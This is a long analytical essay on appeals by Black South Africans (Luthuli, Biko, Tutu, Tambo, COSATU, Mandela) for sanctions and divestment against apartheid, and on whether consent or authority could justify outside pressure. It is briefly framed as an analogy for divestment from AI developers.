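# Appeals for sanctions by Black South Africans as the moral warrant for divestment, and who could make such an appeal about AI risk

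## Apartheid, divestment and the objection that sanctions would hurt Black workers

Apartheid was the system of racial rule under which South Africa's white minority governed the country from 1948 to 1994. From 1959 campaigners abroad tried to weaken it by economic means. They asked shoppers not to buy South African fruit, universities and pension funds to sell shares in companies that did business there, and governments to restrict trade and lending. Opponents replied that this would hurt Black workers, the people the campaign meant to help. The campaigners usually answered that Black South Africans had themselves asked for the pressure and accepted the hardship it would bring. Anyone who urged investors to leave companies building artificial intelligence, for the sake of people the technology might harm, would also face the question of whether such a request can justify outside pressure.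 Many of those people belong to no organisation or are not yet born.

### What apartheid denied Black South Africans

The National Party won power in 1948 and began turning customary segregation into law. Under the Population Registration Act of 1950, the state classified every person as white, coloured (of mixed descent), Indian or African, and most other rights depended on this classification. *South Africa* (1988), a report by the Geneva-based International Commission of Jurists that drew on a 1987 visit by four lawyers it sent, gives the 1985 population as over 29 million, of whom 72 per cent were African and 15.6 per cent white. Activists often used "Black" for everyone not legally classified as white, but the dispute over sanctions mostly concerned Africans.

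Acts of 1913 and 1936 confined African landownership to about 13 per cent of the country. The Group Areas Act of 1950 then assigned each race its own districts in the towns, and officials used it and related laws to clear whole neighbourhoods. After the government proclaimed Sophiatown, a suburb of Johannesburg, a white zone, some 60,000 Africans had to leave.

The pass laws controlled where Africans could go and therefore where they could work. Africans needed permission or an exemption to stay in a "white" urban area for more than seventy-two hours, and they earned exemptions through long lawful residence or employment there. They also had to carry a book with their employer's name and signature in it. Police arrested 262,905 people under these laws in 1983. The government repealed them in 1986, though the International Commission of Jurists found that other laws still kept out Africans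 without a home and job to go to. These restrictions made any job losses from sanctions more serious, because an African who lost a job in Johannesburg might also lose the right to live there and be removed to a "homeland", one of ten poor territories that the government had marked out as the supposed national states of the African peoples.

Africans could not vote for Parliament. The constitution of 1983 added chambers for coloured and Indian voters beside the white one, but none for the African majority. Africans could vote for homeland assemblies and township councils, but these bodies did not control South Africa's trade or borrowing. The people whose jobs sanctions threatened never had a national vote on sanctions or on a party that favoured them. Evidence of whether they accepted that risk had to come from statements by leaders whom no national electorate had chosen, or from opinion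 polls taken in a police state, both of which were weaker than a vote.

### Boycotts, divestment, disinvestment and sanctions

A *boycott* is a refusal to buy. In June 1959, British campaigners used leaflets to ask London shoppers to avoid products including Outspan oranges, Cape apples and Craven A cigarettes, according to AAM Archives, the online history of the campaign. If enough shoppers complied, importers would order less, growers would pick less fruit or accept a lower price for it, and farm workers would lose days of work or their jobs.

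*Divestment* is an investor's sale of shares or bonds in companies linked to a wrong, and it affects wages the least directly. When a university sells its shares in an American carmaker with a plant in Port Elizabeth, somebody else buys them, so the sale itself takes no money from the plant or its payroll. It affects workers only if the share price falls far enough to make it more expensive for the company to raise capital or, more plausibly, if the bad publicity persuades the directors to pull the company out of South Africa.

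That departure is *disinvestment*, a company's withdrawal of its operations or capital. In Thomson (2008), *U.S. Foreign Policy Towards Apartheid South Africa, 1948–1994*, colleges and city governments "divest" and corporations "disinvest". South African sources often use "disinvestment" for both, so respondents could understand a poll question about it either way. The effect on wages depended on how a company left. Workers lost their jobs if it closed the plant and might keep them if it sold to a local buyer, but the new owner did not have to honour commitments such as the Sullivan Principles, a code of workplace conduct that many American firms adopted from 1977.

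*Sanctions* are limits that governments impose on trade, finance or travel. They are comprehensive when they cover nearly all economic relations. A ban on coal imports forces a mine to find other buyers, probably at a discount, or to cut its workforce. A ban on new loans works more slowly. Firms postpone expansion, which hurts job-seekers who never learn which jobs they would have had. Some restrictions can even create work, as when South Africa responded to arms embargoes by building up its own weapons industry.

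*Cost-bearers* are the people who lose jobs, income or other benefits under any of these measures. Besides Black workers, they included white shareholders and managers, who the campaigners hoped would press the government to change. But African labourers had smaller savings to fall back on and less legal freedom to look for work elsewhere.

### The organisations and the course of the campaign

Six organisations recur in the dispute:

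- The African National Congress (ANC), founded in 1912, was the main movement for majority rule. After the government outlawed it in 1960 it worked underground and from exile, and later took up arms.
- The United Democratic Front (UDF) opposed apartheid openly inside the country from August 1983. Boston Review's *A Matter of State* describes a federation that took in church choirs and bicycle clubs as well as trade unions.
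- The Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU) was the biggest Black union federation, with 700,000 members in 14 unions by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).
- Inkatha, a mainly Zulu movement, opposed both apartheid and sanctions. Its leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, was also chief minister of the KwaZulu homeland.
- The South African Council of Churches brought together most of the large Protestant churches. Desmond Tutu, an Anglican bishop, was its general secretary from 1978 to 1985.
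- The British Anti-Apartheid Movement grew out of the 1959 boycott and campaigned for South Africa's complete isolation.

The boycott began on 26 June 1959, when Julius Nyerere, later president of Tanzania, called for a boycott of all South African goods at a meeting of about 500 people in Holborn Hall, London. The idea came from South Africa, where the ANC and its allies, shut out of most lawful protest, were boycotting firms that backed the National Party. The Labour and Liberal parties and the Trades Union Congress supported a month of boycott in March 1960. It drew a lot of publicity but probably removed few South African goods from shops other than some Co-ops, according to AAM Archives, which has no motive to play the campaign down. On 21 March, police at Sharpeville shot dead 69 people protesting against the pass laws. The government outlawed the ANC, the ANC's underground leadership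 asked the United Nations for full economic sanctions, and the British campaigners adopted that aim.

Governments moved slowly. Thomson dates the American arms embargo from 1964, and the UN Security Council made an arms embargo binding on all members in November 1977, but ordinary trade and investment continued. A revolt in the Black townships from September 1984, and the state of emergency that followed in July 1985, changed the politics abroad. President Reagan imposed limited measures by executive order in September 1985. Congress wanted more and enacted the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over his veto in October 1986. The Act barred new American investment, most new loans, and imports of South African coal, steel, uranium, textiles and farm products. It was not comprehensive in the sense given above, because it exempted the strategic minerals that American industry needed. Thomson still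 treats it as the first measure to significantly curtail American economic relations with South Africa. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher refused to follow, and in June 1987 the Anti-Apartheid Movement called for "people's sanctions" instead.

President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC on 2 February 1990. The United States ended most of the Act's sanctions in July 1991, while the government and the ANC were still negotiating. In September 1993 the ANC's leader, Nelson Mandela, asked the United Nations to end economic sanctions, and the General Assembly called for their removal the next month. South Africans of every race voted together for the first time in April 1994.

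### Two objections in one

The objection that sanctions would hurt Black workers is as old as the campaign. AAM Archives' *Boycott* shows that people were already arguing over it in July 1959, in letters to the *Finchley Press*, a north London newspaper. The objection contains two claims that are easy to confuse.

One is a claim about welfare, that sanctions will harm the people they are supposed to help. This is a prediction, and evidence can count for or against it. The relevant evidence concerns how many jobs will go and for how long, whether apartheid will end any sooner, and how much the extra years of apartheid would have harmed the same workers. A defender of sanctions can admit heavy job losses and still deny that Black South Africans will be worse off in the end, if ending apartheid sooner would spare them enough harm.

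The other is a claim about authority, that outsiders have no right to decide for Black South Africans that the hardship is worth enduring. This is the *paternalism objection*, the complaint that outsiders replace a group's judgement of its own good with theirs. Better forecasts of the effects of sanctions would not resolve it. Even if an economist could prove that sanctions would leave every African household better off within fifteen years, a student in California who voted for divestment because of that proof would still be deciding, for miners she had never met, how much hardship they should accept now for freedom later.

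Tennyson Makiwane, an ANC youth leader who joined the London campaigners early in 1959, used to reply that Africans were willing to accept hardship for their freedom. He thereby conceded that the boycott might hurt them, at least for a time, but argued that the decision was theirs and they had made it. The Boycott Movement made the same reply on a larger scale when it printed an appeal from Albert Luthuli, the ANC's president. An *appeal* in this sense is a public request, made by or for people suffering an injustice, that outsiders apply economic pressure. An appeal alone cannot settle whether a boycott would be good for those people, because they can be wrong about what it will do to them. It settles the question of authority only if those who make it can speak for the people the boycott would hurt, and Makiwane was in London with no South African wage to lose.

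### The laws against advocating sanctions

Those who did live on South African wages could not speak freely about sanctions. For most of the period, the state needed no law that mentioned sanctions by name. The Terrorism Act of 1967 carried a minimum sentence of five years in prison and a maximum of death, terms the Press reported in *New S.A. Bill* (1967) when the government published the bill. The offence included acts meant to encourage social change in co-operation with an international body. Anthony Mathews, a South African law professor cited by the International Commission of Jurists, thought that a man who asked a UN agency for money for a poor South African community would be guilty. Asking the UN for an embargo seems to fit the description at least as well.

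The Internal Security Act of 1982 replaced that statute and several others. Its section 54(2), as summarised by South Africa's post-apartheid Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), outlawed causing "prejudice or interruption" to an industry in order to bring about political or economic change, which is close to a definition of a political boycott. The Act also set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for furthering the aims of an unlawful organisation. Since the ANC sought sanctions, a prosecutor could try to charge someone who spoke in favour of them with that offence. Quoting a banned person could bring three years in prison. Anthony Heard, editor of the *Cape Times*, risked both penalties when he printed an interview with the ANC's exiled president, Oliver Tambo, in November 1985, according to *South Africa Blocks Activist's Trip to U.S* (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

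The government expressly banned the promotion of disinvestment or sanctions under the national state of emergency of 12 June 1986. *Organisations attacked*, an article in the bulletin of the International Defence and Aid Fund, a London body that supported political prisoners, describes the regulations, which were issued under the Public Safety Act of 1953. They made it an offence to write, distribute or even possess a "subversive statement", and the definition included such promotion. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison or a fine of R20,000. In July, on the application of a metalworkers' union, the Natal Supreme Court struck out five of the six parts of the definition as too vague, including the one on sanctions.

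The respite was only partial, because new regulations in December 1986 covered the spoken word. Mail & Guardian's *The Emergency made Simple* (1986) warned readers that a remark at the dinner table could now bring ten years in prison. The newspaper's list of forbidden topics included boycotts and the treatment of detainees but not sanctions, and someone answering a pollster at the door could hardly have known what was legal to say. *Curb on organisations*, a later article in the same bulletin, reports that on 24 February 1988 the government barred COSATU specifically from advocating sanctions and stopped nearly all activity by the UDF and 16 other organisations.

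The state could also punish people without convicting them. It took Tutu's passport in 1981 after he returned from Europe and the United States. Allan Boesak, a UDF patron, was awaiting trial for subversion when a magistrate ordered that his passport be returned, and the state revoked it the next day. Police could hold people indefinitely for interrogation. The Human Rights Commission, a monitoring group, counted at least 24,000 detentions under permanent security laws between 1963 and 1990, and another 54,000 under emergency powers, according to South African History Online's *The Legal Veneer*. Since 1981 at least three-quarters of detentions had ended in release without charge. In a University of Cape Town study of 158 former detainees, only 17 per cent said they had not been physically tortured. Police detained people for all kinds of opposition, and support for sanctions was a small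 part of it, but anyone deciding whether to speak had to consider the risk of losing their passport, being detained or being tortured.

A homeland leader or a mine owner could attack sanctions in any newspaper, while a shop steward who praised them took a risk. Public debate inside the country therefore probably understated support for sanctions, and polls may have too, though nobody can now measure by how much. Because of the law, much of the open advocacy came from exiles, who faced neither arrest nor dismissal. An appeal from inside the country is better evidence of sincerity because the speaker risked prison, but it doesn't show how many others agreed.

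Censorship covered facts as well as opinions. South African History Online's *A Crime Against Humanity* describes a law the government passed in 1977, in response to the oil boycott, that banned publishing how the country obtained its oil. It also describes emergency rules against assessing whether illegal boycotts were working. Black South Africans asked by pollsters to weigh the harms of sanctions against the benefits had little lawful access to the ANC's case for sanctions, and not much more to news of their effects.

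## What the ANC, Tutu and the Black unions asked for

The appeal that British campaigners relied on longest is older than any of those laws. On 5 December 1959, five months into the London boycott, Albert Luthuli of the ANC addressed a statement to the British people. G. M. Naicker, president of the South African Indian Congress, and Peter Brown, the white national chairman of the small multiracial Liberal Party, signed it with him.

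### The statement of December 1959

*Joint Statement by Chief Albert Lutuli, Dr. G.M. Naicker and Peter Brown* (1959) begins with the methods that had already failed. Non-white South Africans had sent deputations and petitions to the authorities and had used what little representation they had in Parliament. When that failed, they tried passive resistance and then boycotts at home. But strikes were illegal and they had little spending power to withhold, so they could not put enough pressure on the government by themselves. The statement appeals to Britain in particular because its Parliament had approved the Act of Union, the law that made South Africa a single self-governing state in 1910.

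They asked British people to support a one-month boycott of South African produce as a protest against apartheid and, among other things, the low wages of non-white workers. They set no conditions for calling off the boycott and had no need to, because it had an end date.

The signatories knew the objection that a boycott would hit non-white people first. "This may be so," they replied, but "every organisation which commands any important Non-White support" was in favour of boycotts from abroad, and the alternative was unending discrimination. They were answering the charge of paternalism and hardly addressed the objection about welfare, since they did not forecast how many farm workers would lose wages, or for how long. They reported which organisations were in favour and left British readers to infer that the people who picked the fruit were too, without quite saying that Africans had agreed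 to accept the hardship. All three men held office in their own parties, but none had a mandate specifically from farm workers.

In Britain, the Boycott Movement publicised the appeal to counter the claim that a boycott would hurt Black workers, according to AAM Archives' note on the letters in the Finchley Press, *For and against the boycott* (1959). It printed the text as a leaflet, *A Direct Appeal From South Africa* (Luthuli, Naicker and Brown, 1960), changing "next year" to "this year". The leaflet put the request and the closing plea in capitals and added a box inviting people who were not yet regular boycotters to join in from 1 to 31 March. The movement also ran the statement in its broadsheet, *Boycott News*. The Anti-Apartheid Movement based its boycott campaigns on the statement for the next 35 years, according to the archive's note on that printing, *Appeal from Chief Luthuli*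 (1960).

That is a long time to rely on a request for a one-month boycott. The extension is fairly easy to defend for shoppers, because the signatories also described economic boycott in general as one way for the world to press South Africa. It is harder to defend for anything else. They wrote nothing about loans, shares or factories, so their text gave no permission to a pension trustee who sold mining stock in 1979. Luthuli died in 1967 and could not later widen or withdraw the request. However, the ANC's underground leadership had already widened it in 1960 by asking the United Nations for full sanctions. For investors, this later request matters more than the famous one.

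### Biko on being willing to suffer

Steve Biko was the best-known leader of Black Consciousness, a movement that wanted Black South Africans to organise without white liberals and to shed the sense of inferiority instilled by apartheid. American campaigners valued one remark of his above all. Dellums (1986), a California congressman, quoted it in a letter asking his colleagues to support a bill requiring complete disinvestment, and called it the best argument for the bill. Biko acknowledged the argument that Blacks would lose jobs if foreign investment fell, but answered that this investment supported an unjust system and that Washington would discourage it if it wanted a just South Africa. "We blacks are perfectly willing to suffer the consequences," he said, adding that they were used to suffering.

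Dellums gave no source or date for the Biko quotation. The most likely source is an interview with Biko by Zylstra (1977), *The Struggle for South Africa*, which the magazine *Canadian Forum* published after Biko's death, in its issue for December 1977 and January 1978. South African History Online's *interview steve biko* (2016) dates an interview with him to July 1977, and the two may be the same. If so, Biko spoke about two months before he died in police custody. This identification is probable, not certain, so the evidence doesn't support citing the quotation with a precise date.

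The remark does fit what Biko had written earlier. On 1 December 1976, within a week of his release from 101 days in detention, he prepared a memorandum for the American senator Dick Clark. He listed heavy investment and trade among America's sins in South Africa because they entrenched the white government. He went about as far as the law allowed on trade boycotts and the withdrawal of investment. He told Clark that he spoke for himself and for many followers of Black Consciousness, in and out of jail. He was claiming to speak for a movement, which is a much smaller claim than "we blacks".

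Biko went further than Luthuli by saying that Blacks would lose jobs and would accept the loss. His reason has some force as an argument about welfare. For someone who already lives under pass laws and police raids, losing a job is one more injury among many, and it may be worth bearing if it helps to end the others. But losing the wage that feeds one's children is harder than being used to suffering in general, and Biko did not say how he knew that the people who earned those wages agreed.

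He also asked for less than the complete pull-out Dellums wanted. A government can discourage investment by refusing export credits or advising companies against new plants, while leaving every existing factory in place. Dellums added that American investments employed fewer than 1 per cent of South African workers, which would limit the direct harm of a pull-out whether or not anyone had consented to it.

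Donald Woods, a white South African newspaper editor and friend of Biko's who had fled abroad, said in an interview in The Harvard Crimson's *Investment in South Africa* (1978) that Black leaders wanted foreign corporations out. When the interviewer mentioned prominent Blacks who opposed withdrawal, Woods replied that he suspected most of them secretly favoured it, because the Terrorism Act made it dangerous to say so. He was right about the danger, but his reasoning meant that no Black opponent of withdrawal could count as evidence against him, except the few whose opposition he accepted as genuine. Campaigners continued to use Biko's name after his death. The American Committee on Africa's *Q&A on Divestment* (1981), a pamphlet for American supporters, cites him alongside the ANC.

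### Tutu's deadline

Desmond Tutu won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1984, and Western governments found him harder to dismiss than someone who was exiled or dead. In January 1985, he was still general secretary of the South African Council of Churches and about to become Bishop of Johannesburg when he visited churches in West Germany that helped fund the Council. His remarks there survive in press reports collected in *Tutu will call for sanctions, unless*, so the wording is second-hand.

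Tutu wanted Western governments to insist that Pretoria abolish banning orders, which silenced and confined people without trial, stop forcing communities off their land, and release its detainees or bring them to court. He wanted companies to house Black workers with their families and accept free trade unions. If this did not happen within 18 to 24 months, he said, he would call for punitive economic sanctions. The Dutch foreign ministry's account of his talks in The Hague was slightly different: he asked other countries to hold off from economic sanctions for two years while they gradually increased other kinds of pressure.

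Tutu's appeal was conditional. He had told the government and the companies what would make sanctions unnecessary, so anyone could check whether they had done it, an advantage the 1959 statement lacked. A company that built family housing could point to it. The terms also bound Tutu a little, because his supporters could hold him to them.

On 2 April 1986, Tutu called for punitive sanctions at a press conference in Johannesburg, about fifteen months after the warning and three months before the earlier deadline. By then the township revolt had gone on for a year and a half, and the government had imposed and lifted a state of emergency. The United Nations circulated his statement that month as Tutu (1986), *Bishop Desmond Tutu calls upon the international community to apply punitive sanctions*. Alan Cowell, reporting for the *New York Times*, thought Tutu meant to show the depth of Black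 despair and challenge Western governments to act. Dellums attached Cowell's article to his letter and told colleagues that Tutu risked a charge of treason.

That risk is good evidence that Tutu meant what he said. His mandate is less clear. Churches had chosen him to run a council and then a diocese, but no one had chosen him to decide economic policy for Black workers. He did not need a mandate to tell foreigners that his country faced disaster and that they should act, and they might find his reasons good. But a trustee who sold shares because Tutu had persuaded her was relying on his judgement, and could not claim that his appeal also gave her the permission of Black South Africans.

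### "We are not asking for pity"

On 23 June 1986, at the Royal Commonwealth Society in London, ANC president Oliver Tambo gave the fullest reply to the objection that sanctions would hurt Blacks. Eleven days earlier, the South African government had declared a national emergency and made it an offence to promote sanctions. A Commonwealth mission, the Group of Eminent Persons, had just recommended economic measures after finding that the government was not ready to negotiate. Thatcher was resisting those measures, arguing in part that Blacks would suffer.

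Tambo (1986), in *We have Decided to Liberate Ourselves*, argued that people who warned that Blacks would suffer under sanctions were treating life without sanctions as bearable. He pointed to children dying of hunger in the homelands and to police shooting people while clearing Crossroads, a squatter settlement near Cape Town. He argued that each day of delay added to this suffering, and he expected the harm to multiply a hundredfold if war came instead of sanctions. On his account, a worker's lost wages have to be weighed against the years of apartheid and the deaths in war that sanctions might prevent.

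He then turned from his people's welfare to their right to decide. "We are not asking for pity for our suffering," he said. He wanted support for sacrifices they were already making, and he counted the burden of sanctions among them, alongside death in the struggle, which they were also ready to accept. This is a strong argument, because a foreigner who respected the ANC's decision to risk its members' lives could hardly refuse, out of concern for them, to let them risk their jobs. Refusing would put the foreigner's idea of a tolerable sacrifice in place of theirs. But the argument is strongest for people who had joined the struggle, and a fruit packer in the Cape who had joined nothing would lose her job too.

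Tambo led an organisation that the state had outlawed. A conference of its exiles had re-elected him the year before, but members inside the country could not meet openly to vote. He asked for immediate, comprehensive and mandatory sanctions, including an oil embargo, a ban on trade and finance, and an end to air and sea links. He rejected the partial measures then on offer. He said a ban on new investment would achieve nothing, because hardly anyone was investing anyway, and would reassure Pretoria that Britain did not mean to go further. Sanctions imposed in stages would give Pretoria time to adjust to each one.

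He also took the government's new ban on promoting sanctions as proof that sanctions worked. The ban showed that the government feared sanctions, but a government may fear a measure that will damage its economy without bringing down apartheid. That is the outcome in which Black workers lose most.

*Sanctions Are the Price of Freedom*, published in the *Los Angeles Times* on 12 August 1988, made the same appeal to American readers the day after the House of Representatives voted for comprehensive sanctions. The newspaper's online copy has no byline, but the text introduces the writer as a Black South African and a Christian. The article is franker than the other appeals about the harm sanctions would do. The writer expected comprehensive sanctions to cause short-term distress and more Black unemployment, and called these "prices that we are willing to pay for our freedom". The writer, who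 could be imprisoned for ten years for the article, also asked what price American business would pay.

The writer also stated that most people in South Africa wanted sanctions and accepted the hardship. Luthuli had left readers to infer that those who would suffer felt this way. Opinion polls can test the claim, but it is weak testimony because the writer is unnamed, so readers cannot tell which church or congregation, if any, supported it. Tambo had dismissed limited sanctions, but the writer thought the American measures of 1986 were already working and cited an admission by South Africa's finance minister that they were hurting the economy. An American official who wanted Black approval for partial sanctions could find it in the article but not in Tambo's speech.

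### What the unions resolved

Of these bodies, only COSATU had been built by wage workers in the mines and factories. At its founding congress in Durban, from 29 November to 1 December 1985, 870 delegates represented 33 unions with 449,679 paid-up members, according to *COSATU Launch*. That week, the Weekly Mail (1985) put the membership at 340,000 and reported that 20 Black unions with Black Consciousness leanings were not joining. On either count, no other body that appealed for economic pressure could show as many members whose own jobs were at stake.

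Its main predecessor, the Federation of South African Trade Unions (FOSATU), was worried about its members' jobs, but in June 1984 it judged that pressure for disinvestment had done some good and should not be reduced. Reed (1986), in *Sanctions and Disinvestment*, quotes FOSATU's statement and the resolution COSATU passed at its founding. COSATU supported all forms of international pressure, "including disinvestment or the threat of disinvestment", and said the pressure would have to grow if the government did not change. Reed was writing in a Marxist journal and distrusted any sanctions that capitalist governments or companies imposed, so he had no reason to exaggerate the unions' support for sanctions. This makes his quotations more credible.

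In July 1987, COSATU's second congress adopted separate resolutions on sanctions and on disinvestment, both much more guarded than its 1985 resolution. The collection that COSATU (1987) published that November includes only the newer resolutions on these subjects, so they had presumably replaced the earlier one.

The delegates backed the call for comprehensive and mandatory sanctions and said that only these were likely to put effective pressure on the government. They criticised the selective packages that foreign governments were imposing, which they said would not work against business or the state, caused "serious regional unemployment" and often served the interests of the countries that imposed them. They expected the government and its foreign backers to try to shift the burden of sanctions onto workers, and they complained that organised workers in South Africa had not controlled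 the sanctions campaigns.

It can make sense to oppose sanctions that would cause some unemployment but support sanctions that would cause more, if the chance of success rises faster than the job losses. Suppose that a ban on coal puts thousands of miners out of work and leaves the government in place, while a complete embargo puts far more people out of work but brings the government down within a year or two. A miner could sensibly accept the embargo and reject the coal ban. The coal ban would then be worse for him than either full sanctions or none, and his consent to full sanctions would not include consent to the coal ban alone.

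The measures COSATU particularly wanted included an end to loans and credit for the state, business, municipalities and homelands, and the loss of landing rights for South African Airways. It also wanted other countries to turn away South African tourists, business travellers and sports teams, and to stop recruiting South Africa's skilled workers. A comprehensive embargo would have hurt COSATU's members, but few of the measures its delegates added to the campaign would have cut a Black worker's wages directly, and several would have fallen mostly on whites.

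The unions were harsher about disinvestment as multinational companies were then practising it, calling it "corporate camouflage" that often let a company increase its support for the regime. A year earlier, Reed had described how most departing companies sold their shares to South African firms with idle capital and left the plant where it was. The workforce then answered to a local owner, while the foreign parent could keep earning money by selling that owner parts or technology. COSATU resolved that the country's wealth must remain the property of its people, and that any company planning to leave must give COSATU notice so that the two sides could negotiate in good faith. In an earlier resolution on multinationals, the unions had already complained that managements planned plant closures well in advance to get around union opposition.

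Neither resolution contains a statement like Biko's or Tambo's that Blacks would gladly accept the hardship of sanctions. Such statements came from a movement leader, an exile and an unnamed Christian. The delegates wanted change with "the least pain and suffering" for people who were already suffering greatly, and they treated unemployment as an argument against selective sanctions. They also resolved to educate their members about the possible effects of sanctions and disinvestment, which suggests that many members did not yet know how the policy might affect them. The unions, whose members had the most wages to lose, supported pressure too but bargained over its terms.

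### How far the unions covered what investors were doing

Western investors and governments were doing several different things by 1987, and the resolutions bear on each of them differently.

The American sanctions of 1986 were selective and spared the minerals that American industry needed, which closely fits COSATU's complaint about foreign interests. COSATU did not ask Congress to repeal the sanctions, but a senator could honestly have cited its resolution in their defence only by presenting them as a first step towards the comprehensive sanctions COSATU wanted.

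The 1985 resolution gave companies some justification for withdrawing. After July 1987, a company had that justification only if it gave notice, negotiated and actually left. An American firm that sold its plant to local managers over a weekend and kept supplying them under licence was doing what the unions had condemned.

Neither of the 1987 resolutions mentions divestment. The 1985 wording made it easy to justify, since selling shares is mainly a way to threaten a company with worse publicity until it leaves, and COSATU had endorsed the threat of disinvestment by name. The difficulty by 1987 was that a fund that pressed a company to leave quickly was pushing it towards the hasty sale that COSATU called camouflage. The fund could have avoided this by asking the company to negotiate its exit with the unions and to cut its licensing and supply links when it left. Investors who made those demands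 were doing what organised workers had asked for. Those who only wanted the company's name off their books were not, though they perhaps had the support of Tutu or the ANC.

COSATU passed its resolutions under emergency rule, and the delegates may have kept the wording on disinvestment vague for legal reasons. In February 1988 the government barred COSATU from advocating sanctions, so for the next two years it could not lawfully repeat its request or revise it in light of what happened to its members. The resolutions that investors relied on in 1989 were therefore a poorer guide to what workers wanted. But the government was at fault for that, and if outsiders had to ignore any outdated appeal, every government would have a reason to silence the people who make them.

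### Mandela's two requests

The ban on COSATU's advocacy ended in February 1990, the same month that Nelson Mandela, whom foreigners most wanted to hear, left prison. Hours after his release on 11 February, he told a crowd in Cape Town that lifting sanctions now would risk aborting the move towards ending apartheid. In June he asked the United States Congress to keep sanctions in place. He held no elected public office, but he spoke for an ANC that could once again hold meetings and recruit members. Sanctions had been in force for several years, so he was asking people to go on bearing hardship they had already experienced. Some foreign supporters wanted to go further. The Christian Science Monitor's *Step Up Sanctions*, published in May, argued for more pressure because both officials and opponents of apartheid in South Africa credited sanctions with a part in his release.

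Governments mostly did what they had already planned. Britain dropped its voluntary ban on new investment in the same month that Mandela asked for sanctions to continue, and the European Community ended its ban in December. President Bush lifted the main American sanctions in July 1991, over the ANC's objections. He applied the conditions that Congress had written into the Act in 1986, such as the release of political prisoners, and the Act gave no Black South African organisation a say in whether the South African government had met them. Many American states, cities and universities kept their restrictions. They had generally acted in the name of Black South Africans, and they were more willing than national governments to let the ANC decide when they should stop.

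On 24 September 1993, Mandela, by then the ANC's president, told the United Nations that the time had come to end economic sanctions. The day before, the South African Parliament had passed a law creating a Transitional Executive Council, through which the ANC and other parties would help to supervise the government until the election. Mandela had tied the request to an event that anyone could verify, as Tutu had in 1985. His reason was also about welfare, because a new government would need investment and jobs for the people who had gone without them.

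This time governments complied quickly. The General Assembly called for an end to economic sanctions on 8 October, two weeks after the speech. In November the United States Congress repealed most of what remained of the 1986 Act and urged states, cities and private institutions to drop their own measures. Those measures took longer to end because each city council and board of trustees had to repeal its own rule. The Security Council kept the arms embargo until May 1994, after the election.

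Mandela could end the restrictions more easily than he could reverse their effects. A pension fund that repealed its policy could buy South African shares again but did not have to, and a company that had sold its factory in 1987 could not reopen it.

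## How an appeal could justify outside pressure: consent, authority, evidence and deference

Campaigners abroad quoted Luthuli, Biko, Tutu and the unions for much the same purpose, to show that they could rightly apply pressure that might put Black workers out of work. They needed a *warrant*, meaning whatever makes it permissible for outsiders to risk harming the people they want to help. They seldom explained how a request from some South Africans could warrant harming others.

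An appeal for sanctions could justify outside pressure in at least four ways. The people at risk may have consented. Their movement may have had the authority to decide for them. The speakers may have known better than foreigners what would work. Or outsiders who side with the oppressed may owe them *deference*, which means acting on their judgement about what to do even when the outsiders disagree. Each of these requires something different of the speakers. Tutu, for instance, knew a great deal about apartheid, but no miner had authorised him to give up the miner's wage.

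### Consent

The consent argument holds that if the workers who stand to lose their jobs through sanctions freely agree to the loss, outsiders who bring it about may harm them but do not wrong them. People have a right that others not deliberately harm them, but they can waive it. A patient who consents to surgery waives this right, so the surgeon does not commit an assault, even if the operation goes badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* describes consent in this way and gives Black South Africans as its example.

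The philosopher Joy Gordon (1999) put the argument from consent most strongly in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"*. She opposed sanctions, in particular those that had impoverished Iraq since 1990, because she thought they worked like a siege, hurting the weakest people in a country in order to move its rulers. Many people thought sanctions on South Africa had been right, which posed a problem for her argument. She replied that several sectors of the Black population, which the sanctions hit hardest, had explicitly supported them, so that there was "explicit, informed consent by those harmed". A boxer's consent to risk injury does not justify assaulting people who have agreed to nothing, and in the same way consent in South Africa could not justify sanctions on Iraq. She has not softened this view, and her *Introduction* (2025) to a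 collection on sanctions calls South Africa an anomaly.

The boxing comparison serves Gordon's purpose, but it also shows how much she assumed about South Africa. A boxer consents for himself, knows roughly what a punch does, and can stop the fight. Her evidence of consent in South Africa is that "several sectors" of the population were in favour. An association of boxers that endorses the sport has not agreed to a punch on behalf of each member, let alone the spectators.

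The argument from consent works only if each person whom the outside pressure would hurt agrees to it, either in person or through someone she has appointed to agree for her. She must know roughly what she is agreeing to and be free to refuse. She must also agree to the specific measure that outsiders take. COSATU, for example, supported comprehensive sanctions but not selective ones.

The South African appeals meet these conditions only in part, at best. Biko said that "we blacks" were willing to suffer the consequences, but he could waive only his own complaint and those of people who had authorised him. COSATU had members and a voting procedure, but its plan in 1987 to educate them about sanctions suggests that their consent was not yet informed. *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy*, another article Gordon published the same year, notes that people under sanctions often resolve to endure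 them out of national pride, which is quite different from consenting to them. Biko's statement that Blacks were used to suffering is a reason to expect that they would endure sanctions, not that they would consent to them.

Pattison (2015), in *The Morality of Sanctions*, is more favourable to sanctions than Gordon but more doubtful about consent. He thinks consent to sanctions is unlikely to be free, and that the consent Black South Africans gave would clearly fall short of the more demanding notions of consent. One reason for doubt is that they had only bad options, since they could keep their jobs under apartheid or lose them in the hope of ending it. That alone does not make consent invalid, because a cancer patient also chooses between bad options and can still validly consent to surgery. A better reason is that the law made it dangerous to agree to sanctions openly, and silence cannot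 count as consent.

### Authority

Few political decisions have everyone's consent. A union can call a strike, and a parliament can declare war, over the objections of people who will suffer for it. The argument from authority treats the choice of how to fight apartheid as a decision of this kind:

1. It is for an oppressed people to decide how to pursue its own liberation and how much hardship to accept on the way.
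2. Some person or body is entitled to make that decision for the people.
3. That body has asked outsiders for economic pressure.
4. Outsiders who apply the pressure are therefore carrying out the people's decision and not replacing it with their own.

This is the most direct reply to the paternalism objection. In a 2000 article on paternalism and contract law, the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that paternalism is wrong because it substitutes one person's judgement for another's. One person takes over a matter within another's legitimate control because she thinks her own judgement about it is better. On Shiffrin's account, this does not require force, and a person can do it by refusing to act.

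Applied to South Africa, her account can turn the objection against the people who raised it, as Tambo did when he said that the ANC was not asking for pity. On her account, a British minister is being paternalistic if he rejects sanctions because he thinks he knows better than Africans what they can bear, but not if he rejects them to protect jobs in Britain, though that may be selfish.

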